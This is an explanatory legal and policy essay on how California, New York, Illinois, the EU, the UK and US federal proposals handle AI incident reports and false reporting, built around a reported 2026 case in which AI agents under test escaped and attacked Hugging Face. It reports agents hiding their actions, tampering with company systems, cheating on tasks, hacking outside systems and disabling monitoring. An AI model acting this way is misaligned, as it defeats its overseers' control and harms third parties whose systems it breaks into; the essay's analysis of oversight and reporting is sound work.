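| 16 November | Bonta sues |

The August report was much franker than anything Cruise filed in the month after its crash. OpenAI wrote that some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour, tampered with company systems and cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). No known law required OpenAI to publish any of this.

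But many of those details first came out five weeks after the announcement, and the number of attackers had grown from one or two to about 700. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defended the earlier revisions, arguing that a company fails the public when it changes its account silently, not when it adds dated corrections. That is a fair standard, and OpenAI met it better than Cruise, which told NHTSA after ten days that it had nothing to add.

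OpenAI still chose what to publish, and outsiders could examine the systems involved only because it gave them access. The headline of Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, refers to "what OpenAI still hasn't disclosed". Fifteen states also demanded more transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

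### What SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as OpenAI, count as large frontier developers and must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

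A developer reports a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The rules work as follows:

- **Deadline.** The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **Contents.** The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.
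- **Updates.** A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Each of these rules is looser than its equivalent for cars or medical devices. NHTSA asked Cruise to describe events before, during and after a crash, which left the company little room to argue that it could omit the dragging. A requirement for a "short and plain statement" leaves more room for that argument. Olympus committed a crime by not sending the FDA supplementary reports on infections linked to its scopes, but a frontier developer in the same position would not have to send any.

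SB 53 also sets no rules for incidents that a developer decides not to report. A medical device maker must keep its reasons for not reporting an incident on file for the FDA, but a frontier developer's lawyers can conclude that an incident does not qualify, and California may never learn that they considered the question.

The incident reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets redacted. The office must also produce a public summary each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

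Keeping reports secret might make developers more candid, since the reports would not immediately reach journalists or people with a reason to sue. But it also excludes readers who could notice an omission. Hugging Face's security staff would be well placed to spot an error in OpenAI's account of the attack, but they would have no right to read the report.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

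On paper, SB 53 is stricter than the federal false-statement offence in two ways. It covers misleading statements, so a developer could not rely on literal truth, as Safavian did over his golf trip. It also protects a statement made in good faith only if the statement was reasonable, whereas even a sincere but irrational reading of the law can be a defence to a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

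The penalty is much weaker. SB 53 creates no crime, only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek and only against large frontier developers. The ban also concerns catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a report that misdescribed how a robot killed one person. The attorney general could argue that a false report doesn't meet SB 53's reporting requirement, but nobody seems to have tested that argument in court.

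### How the reporting duty shrank

SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any event that demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, whether or not anybody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified.

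SB 53 changed as it went through the legislature in 2025. An early California State Assembly staff analysis describes a bill that would have required developers to report to the attorney general and defined catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a later Assembly analysis, the reports went to the emergency office instead, and the death threshold had fallen to 50.

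Lowering the death threshold made the bill slightly stricter, but other changes mattered more. Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident mostly to events that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers also no longer had to report directly to the official who could sue them. That official can still see the reports, but they now go first to an office that cannot impose penalties. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it was unclear what consequences the reports would have.

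### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable event | The July attack | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without permission, and this causes death or injury | Agents got deep into OpenAI's systems, but there are no reports of injuries | No |
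| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | It was a cyberattack without human oversight, as the definition requires, but the known harm was access to five datasets, far from 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there are no reports of injuries | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents tried to conceal what they were doing | Arguably |

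The state told reporters that the hack fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack was clearly below the threshold for injuries and damage.

It is harder to say whether the clause on deception applies. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would hide things from OpenAI, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not obviously apply. OpenAI could answer that evading detection is part of hacking, so a test of hacking also tests evasion. It would have more trouble denying the increase in risk. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models are now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient.

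If the clause had applied, OpenAI would have had to file its report by 5 August at the latest, because it had discovered the attack by 21 July. The emergency office would have had a formal account three weeks before the public got a detailed one. OpenAI could also have broken the law by misdescribing the attack in that report.

The discovery that OpenAI reported in October seems to fit the clause better. Agents that the company used internally, outside any test, could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI is the first to judge whether that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders do not know whether it filed one.

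The emergency office must also accept incident reports from members of the public, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. A developer's employees and the outside experts who test its models are the people most likely to know about a hidden incident. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it does not protect outside evaluators, so a firm like METR would be taking a risk if it reported a client.

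### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. He mainly accuses OpenAI of promising the public secure testing and robust monitoring while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that Bonta alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI knew of at least 53 incidents that it had not made public.

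That condition matters because a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a web page it should not have reached to the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that some of the other incidents were serious, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases that hold health information. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many of the 80 were serious. The 27 may simply be the ones OpenAI thought worth publishing.

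OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents, and it acknowledged about three times as many when an official with subpoena power asked. The figures do not show that OpenAI lied to the state, since the larger one came from OpenAI. If anything, they suggest that developers disclose more in response to official questions than they do voluntarily.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He claims it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of having "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

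If this is true, OpenAI openly withheld information from a regulator. The attorney general's office knows what it asked for and did not get, and it can ask a court to order the rest, though an open refusal can still waste months. NHTSA did not have this advantage with Cruise, because Cruise's report looked complete.

### What California wants from the court

The complaint relies on two old, broad kinds of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air, and Bonta applies it to the risk that OpenAI's testing creates for other people's computers.

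He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than Cruise's criminal fine. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a misleading statement reached. Under that method, a statement that reached a million people could cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion to set smaller amounts, so the actual penalty would probably be far lower, but OpenAI can't rule out a very large one.

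The first page of the complaint cites these two laws but not SB 53, even though SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework for handling severe risks. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the monitoring described in its version, the Preparedness Framework. Bonta can still rely on such a breach indirectly, since a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

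The older laws also suit the Attorney General better than SB 53. They cover what OpenAI told the public about its safety in general, while SB 53 covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework. They let him seek a court order and the company's profits, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he generally has to prove only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Criminal prosecutors would have to prove at least that somebody knew the statement was false.

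OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general.

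The argument that OpenAI was singled out has some force. If other labs have had similar incidents and published less, California has sued the company that gave it the most evidence. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and on a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Similarly, when prosecutors found Boeing in breach, their reasons included false factory stamps that Boeing had told them about. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude from both cases that the lab should publish less.

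Pusateri's statement does not address the allegation about the undisclosed incidents, however, because OpenAI could have published a lot about one attack and nothing about dozens of others. The case is less than three weeks old, and OpenAI may well explain in court why it disclosed some incidents and not others.

### Could a false report to California be a crime?

If a later incident does meet the definition and a developer deliberately files a false account of it with the emergency office, SB 53 provides only for the civil penalty, but other laws might apply.

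The federal false-statement offence mostly does not cover lies told to California's emergency office under SB 53, because it applies to matters before the federal government. Courts have applied it to lies told to state agencies that spend federal money or help to enforce federal rules, but a state office administers SB 53, which is a state law. The offence could apply if Congress or a federal agency creates a similar reporting duty. SB 53 lets the emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, and if a developer then lied to the federal agency, the employee responsible would risk five years in prison.

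The false-record offence that Cruise admitted depends on which investigation the lie was meant to affect, not on who receives the document. If the FBI were investigating a hack by a developer's AI agents, and an employee falsified the report to California to mislead the FBI, prosecutors could bring the charge. They would have to prove that the employee had the federal investigation in mind, which would be difficult if the report went only to the state.

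California has a more promising offence of its own in section 115 of its Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. In 2004 an appeal court applied the section to false fishing records that a boat operator had to submit to the state, although "instrument" suggests deeds and court papers. An incident report is also a record that a business must submit to a state agency. Defence lawyers could argue that the legislature did not mean to cover confidential forms, and no case about an AI developer seems to have settled the question.

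Another section of the Penal Code makes it a felony to prepare a false document for use in an official inquiry. That fits false answers to a subpoena better than a false first report. Similarly, federal prosecutors could charge Uber's Sullivan with obstruction because the FTC had already opened an investigation. OpenAI is now under investigation, so its answers to Bonta carry more criminal risk than its public statements in July did. Bonta has not accused OpenAI of falsifying any answers.

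The other charge against Sullivan, hiding somebody else's felony, also fits awkwardly. A person who broke into Hugging Face would probably have committed a federal crime. But the federal hacking law requires intent, and a developer whose agents escape has not intended the break-in. Without a felony, the charge does not apply, even if the developer hides the whole incident.

A deliberate lie in a report to California could probably lead to prosecution, but under a law not written with AI in mind. A developer that files nothing faces a much lower risk of prosecution, as in other industries.

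Florida opened the one known criminal investigation of OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A month after opening the investigation, Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, TechRadar reported. Both cases concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to its users and other people, not incident reports. According to Boone, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot when California filed its case.

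### Attempts to strengthen the law

Wiener told Pho that California should have kept his original bill. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law than SB 53 in August, after its agents' actions had shown how little the existing law covered. The request may be sincere, but it also serves the company's interests. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the July attack and now faces a lawsuit that draws on its disclosures. A wider duty to report would put the same burden on competitors who have kept quiet.

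The legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left little time to act on the request, and it does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. A new session begins on 7 December. Legislators could copy parts of the stricter rules from New York, Illinois and the European Union, or go back to the wording of SB 1047. The most useful change would be to require firms to report a loss of control whether or not anybody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to describe more than 80 incidents to the state, and a false description would itself have been a violation.

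Such a duty could also produce far more reports than the state can investigate, a problem NHTSA and the FDA already have. The emergency office has little experience with AI, and if it had to read about every agent that opened a forbidden web page, it could easily miss another incident like the Hugging Face one. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring immediate reports only when a model reaches someone else's systems or interferes with its developer's monitoring, and a periodic count of all other incidents. That count would have let the state compare 80 with 27 without subpoenaing anyone.

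## Penalties for false reports in laws and proposals written for AI

California's SB 53 punishes false statements about catastrophic risk only with civil penalties. New York, Illinois and the European Union also rely on fines. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further, but applies only to vehicles. Under the Act, a self-driving company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information, and people who work for the company can go to prison. A bipartisan group of US senators wants criminal liability for companies whose AI agents hack into computers, but that would not cover companies that hide the hacking.

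### The UK offence for self-driving companies

Under the Act, the government authorises a type of vehicle to drive itself, and a company is responsible for how it drives. Services with nobody on board to take over also need a licensed operator. The company and the operator are both "regulated bodies".

Under section 24, a regulated body commits an offence if it provides information relevant to vehicle safety that is false or misleading in a material respect, or if it fails to provide safety information that it was required to provide. The first part covers statements that are true but misleading, which avoids the gap that *Thompson* left in US law. The second covers companies that file nothing, which US prosecutors can rarely charge outside the medical device industry.

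Prosecutors do not have to prove that any employee meant to deceive. The company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. The trial therefore focuses more on how the company prepares its reports than on what one person was thinking.

Cruise would probably have struggled with that defence, because its review process let the false report through even though a lawyer who received the draft knew about the dragging. A company with a better process and one dishonest engineer might be acquitted under the UK rule, but US law would hold it guilty of the engineer's crime if he lied partly for its benefit.

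Individuals can also be guilty. Each regulated body must name a person who answers for the information it supplies, and prosecutors can charge that person, or a senior manager who agreed to the offence or connived at it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Naming someone in advance would make it harder for a company to spread a decision so widely that nobody seems responsible for it. But it might also give the company a scapegoat, as Forkner said he was for Boeing.

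If someone is killed or seriously injured, an aggravated offence carries up to 14 years in prison. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, designed this offence so that prosecutors would have to show that the false or missing information concerned a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident, and that such an incident then happened. They would not have to prove that the lie caused the death or injury.

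The longer sentence applies only if the harm comes after the false statement. Boeing's pilots misled the FAA about MCAS before either crash, so a similar lie about a self-driving car could qualify. Cruise made its false report after its car had dragged a woman, so the report would have counted as the aggravated offence only if another Cruise car had later dragged somebody.

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended these crimes in their 2022 joint report, *Automated Vehicles*. They did not want to prosecute companies each time a car broke a traffic rule. A self-driving car that runs a red light has no driver to convict, and they thought a regulator would learn more if companies could report such errors, fix them and face regulatory sanctions at worst. But the regulator would then rely on the companies for nearly everything it knew about safety, so the Commissions reserved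 serious criminal penalties for companies that misled it. Existing law left a gap because corporate manslaughter requires a gross failure that caused a death, and only an organisation can be convicted of it.

This division is sensible, since a company gains little by hiding a driving error if the error itself isn't a crime. It is untested, though. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and no company can be prosecuted until the government has authorised one under the Act. The offence covers only vehicles, so it doesn't apply to chatbots or hacking agents.

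### Fines in New York, Illinois and the EU

The table sets the UK offence beside the New York and EU rules.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised self-driving companies and licensed operators | Regulations will set it | None, but due diligence is a defence | 2 years in prison, or 14 if someone is killed or seriously hurt, and an unlimited fine |
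| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No intent needed for a missed report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None, but intent can raise the fine | €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover for a false answer to an official request; national law largely sets the rest |
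| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | "Without undue delay" | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

Large companies face the higher of the two EU figures. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, 3 percent would be €600 million, enough to matter to its managers. New York's $1 million penalty would matter much less. The state legislature originally passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before the law was final. The penalties in California's bill were reduced in the same way.

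New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul's office described the reporting deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred, which is less strict if the company can take its time deciding. The FDA's deadline for device makers runs from when any employee learns of the event, which leaves their lawyers much less room to delay its start.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the state attorney general can sue a developer for a false statement or a missing report. The act makes neither a crime, but an existing state crime would fit a false report quite well. Under New York's penal law, it is a misdemeanour to offer a public office a written "instrument" knowing that it contains false information and believing that the office will file it. If the person also intends to defraud the state, it is a felony with a maximum of four years in prison. New York defines "instrument" broadly,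 so a developer's employee who lied in a report there would find it harder than in California to argue that the crime does not cover incident reports. Prosecutors have not been able to test this, because no developer has yet had to file a report.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audit could do more for honest reporting than a larger fine. If the audit includes checking incident counts, an auditor with access to a company's logs might find, without a subpoena, a gap like the one between OpenAI's public and private counts.

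In the EU, the deadlines for reporting incidents with general-purpose AI models come from a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign it commit to sending the EU's AI Office a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm, with a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the code, so it may have owed the AI Office a report on the Hugging Face attack if the code applied to the experimental models involved, even though California's law apparently did not cover the attack. Nothing public shows whether OpenAI filed a report.

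For high-risk systems, the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of turnover for breaking the main safety rules, but only up to 1 percent for answering an official's question falsely. If the true answer would reveal a safety breach, the company can risk the smaller fine to try to avoid the larger one. For general-purpose models, the cap is 3 percent for both offenses, so companies can't make this trade.

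### What US prosecutors will look for

The US government has no reporting law of this kind for AI developers, but the Department of Justice (2026), together with its Super Intelligence Task Force, issued guidance for prosecutors on 3 December. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general, so the guidance covers ordinary business software as well as the most powerful models. Dille (2026) reported in November, in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI.

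The Justice Department's nine-page memo explains how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme, its internal system for preventing and catching crimes, when deciding whether to charge the company and on what terms. The memo imposes no new duties, and the department says it does not aim to be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Several of the memo's points are relevant to incident reports.

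Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not in itself make anyone a criminal. Prosecutors must prove every element of an existing offence, including the state of mind. On that reading, a developer does not commit a crime merely because its agents escape from a test, but it could commit one by lying about the escape afterwards. The Law Commission made roughly the same distinction, though the department reached it by applying old statutes rather than writing a new one.

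Some offences accept willful blindness in place of knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, lists willful blindness among the memo's ordinary rules of guilt. For example, an executive might hear that agents have been disabling their monitoring, tell staff not to open the logs, and then sign a statement that the company knows of no such incidents. The executive could not rely on never having read the logs. By contrast, the memo states that weak controls alone do not, under most statutes, prove the state of mind that a crime requires.

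Prosecutors should also ask whether the company's records allow "a reliable account" of what people told the system to do, what warnings they had, and what the system did. The memo's example is zero data retention, where the company that provides a model does not store the prompts or the answers. Many customers choose it to protect privacy, and the memo does not forbid it. But if an agent changes a supplier's contract overnight and emails the other side, and nobody has kept the prompts and answers, the customer may be unable to describe the incident truthfully even if it wants to. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the customer kept other evidence.

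The memo's emphasis on records could matter a great deal for honest reporting. Stored data revealed both the second movement of Cruise's car and the snapshot that Tesla had failed to produce in the *Benavides* case. If a company never stores such data, there is nothing for it to delete or for investigators to find. However, the memo does not require any particular way of keeping records. It affects a company only once prosecutors have opened a case, and a company that destroys its logs early enough may reduce the chance that they ever open one.

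Under the memo, prosecutors may also credit a compliance programme that failed to prevent a crime. Detection that leads to "timely remediation and self-reporting" can strongly support a finding that the programme worked. Telling employees or a model to "follow the law" is not enough. Prosecutors will want to know what the company allowed the system to do and who was responsible for monitoring it.

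One footnote cites the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets the government recover three times its losses from companies that defraud it. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15 to 30 percent. An engineer who knows that a developer lied about incidents to sell its models to a federal agency could therefore have a strong financial reason to report it, whereas SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but does not pay them.

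### Leniency for companies that disclose first

Under a broader US Justice Department policy, companies that report their own crimes early can avoid prosecution. The department adopted its first department-wide version in March 2026, covering voluntary disclosure, cooperation and repair of the damage, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Before that, different offices had their own versions. The department's new Fraud Division must also follow the wider policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

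The Criminal Division had already made the offer more definite in May 2025. A company that voluntarily disclosed its crime, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could expect not to be prosecuted, unless there were aggravating circumstances. A company that tried to meet these requirements but missed one, a "near miss", would in most cases get a three-year non-prosecution agreement, according to Benesch's *Compliance and Self-Disclosure of Misconduct Must be Top Priorities for Corporate Organizations* (2025). The newer terms make an outcome like Uber's in 2022 more predictable.

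The offer has two large limits for incident reports. First, it rewards a company for disclosing a crime, and most AI incidents aren't crimes. A developer whose agents have escaped from a sandbox has nothing to confess to prosecutors unless an employee lies to a regulator about the escape. So the policy gives the developer a reason to correct a false report, but no reason to report the incident in the first place.

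The other limit is that a disclosure normally has to reach prosecutors before the government is about to find out anyway. NHTSA already had Cruise's video when the false report arrived, so Cruise could have earned credit only by going to prosecutors before the agency noticed the dragging, and it could not have known how little time it had. Companies whose regulators hold no evidence have much longer to decide whether to disclose, so they have much less reason to hurry.

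A correction sent to one agency may not count as disclosure to another. A company might amend a false crash report with NHTSA and assume it has disclosed the falsehood, while prosecutors learn of it from a newspaper. A sensible rule would treat a prompt, complete correction to the regulator as disclosure to prosecutors as well.

### The Senate's AI Agent Accountability Act

The attack on Hugging Face and later incidents pushed the Senate towards criminal liability. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations or systems. On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham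 (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had already formally introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to do so.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarised its terms:

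- An operator, meaning whoever deploys an agent, would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers.

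All of these penalties are for the harm itself. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or misuses their most advanced models. The bill's reported terms would not change that, and none of them penalises a company for lying about a hack.

If the developer's offence were applied to OpenAI's July attack, the dispute would be about whether the company's sandbox and monitoring were reasonable. OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they could. The best evidence on whether its safeguards were reasonable is the material OpenAI itself published, including its admission that agents had tampered with company systems.

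The bill could discourage honest reporting. A developer that describes an escape in detail already risks a lawsuit and bad publicity, and under the bill it would also be giving prosecutors evidence of a possible felony. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their employees do. An engineer who had approved the sandbox might sensibly refuse to explain its faults to the colleague writing the incident report, which would leave the report less complete.

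The bill might also punish some concealment indirectly. Prosecutors charged Uber's security chief with hiding somebody else's felony, but that charge doesn't fit an AI escape today. If the bill made it a felony for a developer to let an AI escape through carelessness, an employee who had no part in the carelessness but helped cover up the escape could face that charge. The senators do not appear to have mentioned this effect, and it would be a strange way to create a duty of honesty, because the duty would fall on people who concealed the incident without having caused it.

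Two other Hawley bills also focus mostly on harm. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to covering incident reporting. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control. However, its penalty of at least $1 million a day is civil and applies to developers that deploy a model without going through the tests. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January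 2027 will lapse.

### Arguments for and against criminal liability

Supporters argue mostly from incentives. Hawley compared an AI agent with any other product and said that if a reckless design crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Murphy thought executives should face possible jail time. The Cruise and Boeing cases give them some support, because both companies lost far more in other ways than they paid in criminal penalties, and a company cannot serve a prison term for an executive.

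Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a comparison with an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, not wanting it to hurt anybody but knowing that it could. This is a fair argument for punishing carelessness, and it answers the objection that nobody told the agents to break in. It is a much weaker argument for punishing a company that took proper precautions but whose agents got around them, which is closer to how developers describe their own incidents.

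The main legal objection is about intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be a "pretty big stretch" to say that the companies meant to hack anyone, and that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to them. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thought existing statutes could apply to a company that tested its agents recklessly. The bill would drop the need for intent. Ohm thought criminal law had a role but warned that the need to prove intent, a test written for human defendants, could limit it. He wanted strict civil liability for developers, which would make them pay whether or not they had been careless.

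That proposal would have fewer side effects on reporting, because an insurer can cover damages and an engineer does not need a lawyer before discussing an incident that can cost only the company money. Developers would still have a reason, as they do now, to conceal incidents that victims hadn't traced to them.

Most Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both argued that the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and the White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Competitiveness is a reasonable objection to criminalizing careless testing, since a developer might test less or more slowly, but a weak objection to criminalizing lies to a regulator, because telling the truth about an incident takes hardly any time. None of the senators seems to have made that distinction.

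Prosecutors' discretion is a more serious problem. Zweiback said that the department would have to decide whether "to make an example out of the particular company". At least four developers have disclosed similar incidents, and a broad standard such as "should have known" would allow a case against any of them, so prosecutors would have to choose which to charge. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models intending to commit a crime, which would spare all four, but another director could choose differently. Courts rarely accept claims of selective prosecution, which require a defendant to show that prosecutors did not charge similar offenders and had an improper motive, such as punishing speech.

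The December guidance adds slightly to this worry. It treats the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September as informative, so a prosecutor could view a company more favorably for following it. That may be sensible where the accord describes good practice, but companies that fell out with the administration over the accord would have reason to wonder how much the dispute had affected the department's view of their controls.

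A narrower offence would leave less room for selective prosecution. A judge can check the company's own logs to see whether a report left out something important, and prosecutors would have to explain why they ignored a similar omission by a competitor. The UK offence has this advantage, although the regulator must still decide which omissions to refer to prosecutors.

Giving state attorneys general a role would reduce the risk that a friendly administration protects a company. It would also let more officials pick targets, many of them elected and some running for higher office. State officials often enforce federal laws in civil court, but federal prosecutors normally handle federal crimes, and a bill that let states bring criminal cases under the hacking law would probably face a constitutional challenge.

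States don't need help from Congress to punish lies in the reports they require, as long as their reporting laws survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the industry has lobbied for a single national law. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty to report, New York's felony for false filings would remain in force, but developers would no longer have to file incident reports.

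## Whether the threat of punishment makes firms report honestly: models and evidence

Whether a company reports an incident honestly depends partly on what it would lose by doing so and how likely a lie is to be discovered. Economists have modelled that choice since the early 1990s, and researchers have tested parts of the models on polluters and price-fixing cartels. Aviation safety officials found that pilots and air traffic controllers report far more when nobody can punish them for what they report, which seems to conflict with the idea that the threat of punishment encourages honesty.

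### The company's choice

Suppose a company's system has failed, and an honest report would cost it C in recalls, lost permits, lawsuits and bad publicity. If the company lies, the regulator finds out with probability p. The company then pays C, because the failure is now known, plus a penalty L for the lie. If the regulator does not find out, the company pays nothing.

An honest report therefore costs C for certain, and a lie costs p(C + L) on average. Honesty is cheaper when C is less than p(C + L), which is the same as saying that

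L > C(1 − p)/p

Suppose honestly reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million. If the company thinks a lie would have a 30 percent chance of being discovered, then L, the additional loss if it is caught, must exceed about $117 million for honesty to have the lower expected cost. If it thinks the chance is 90 percent, L only has to exceed about $5.6 million.

| Chance that the lie comes out | Extra penalty needed if honesty costs $50 million | Extra penalty needed if honesty costs $5 million |
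|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | $45 million |
| 30% | $117 million | $11.7 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $5 million |
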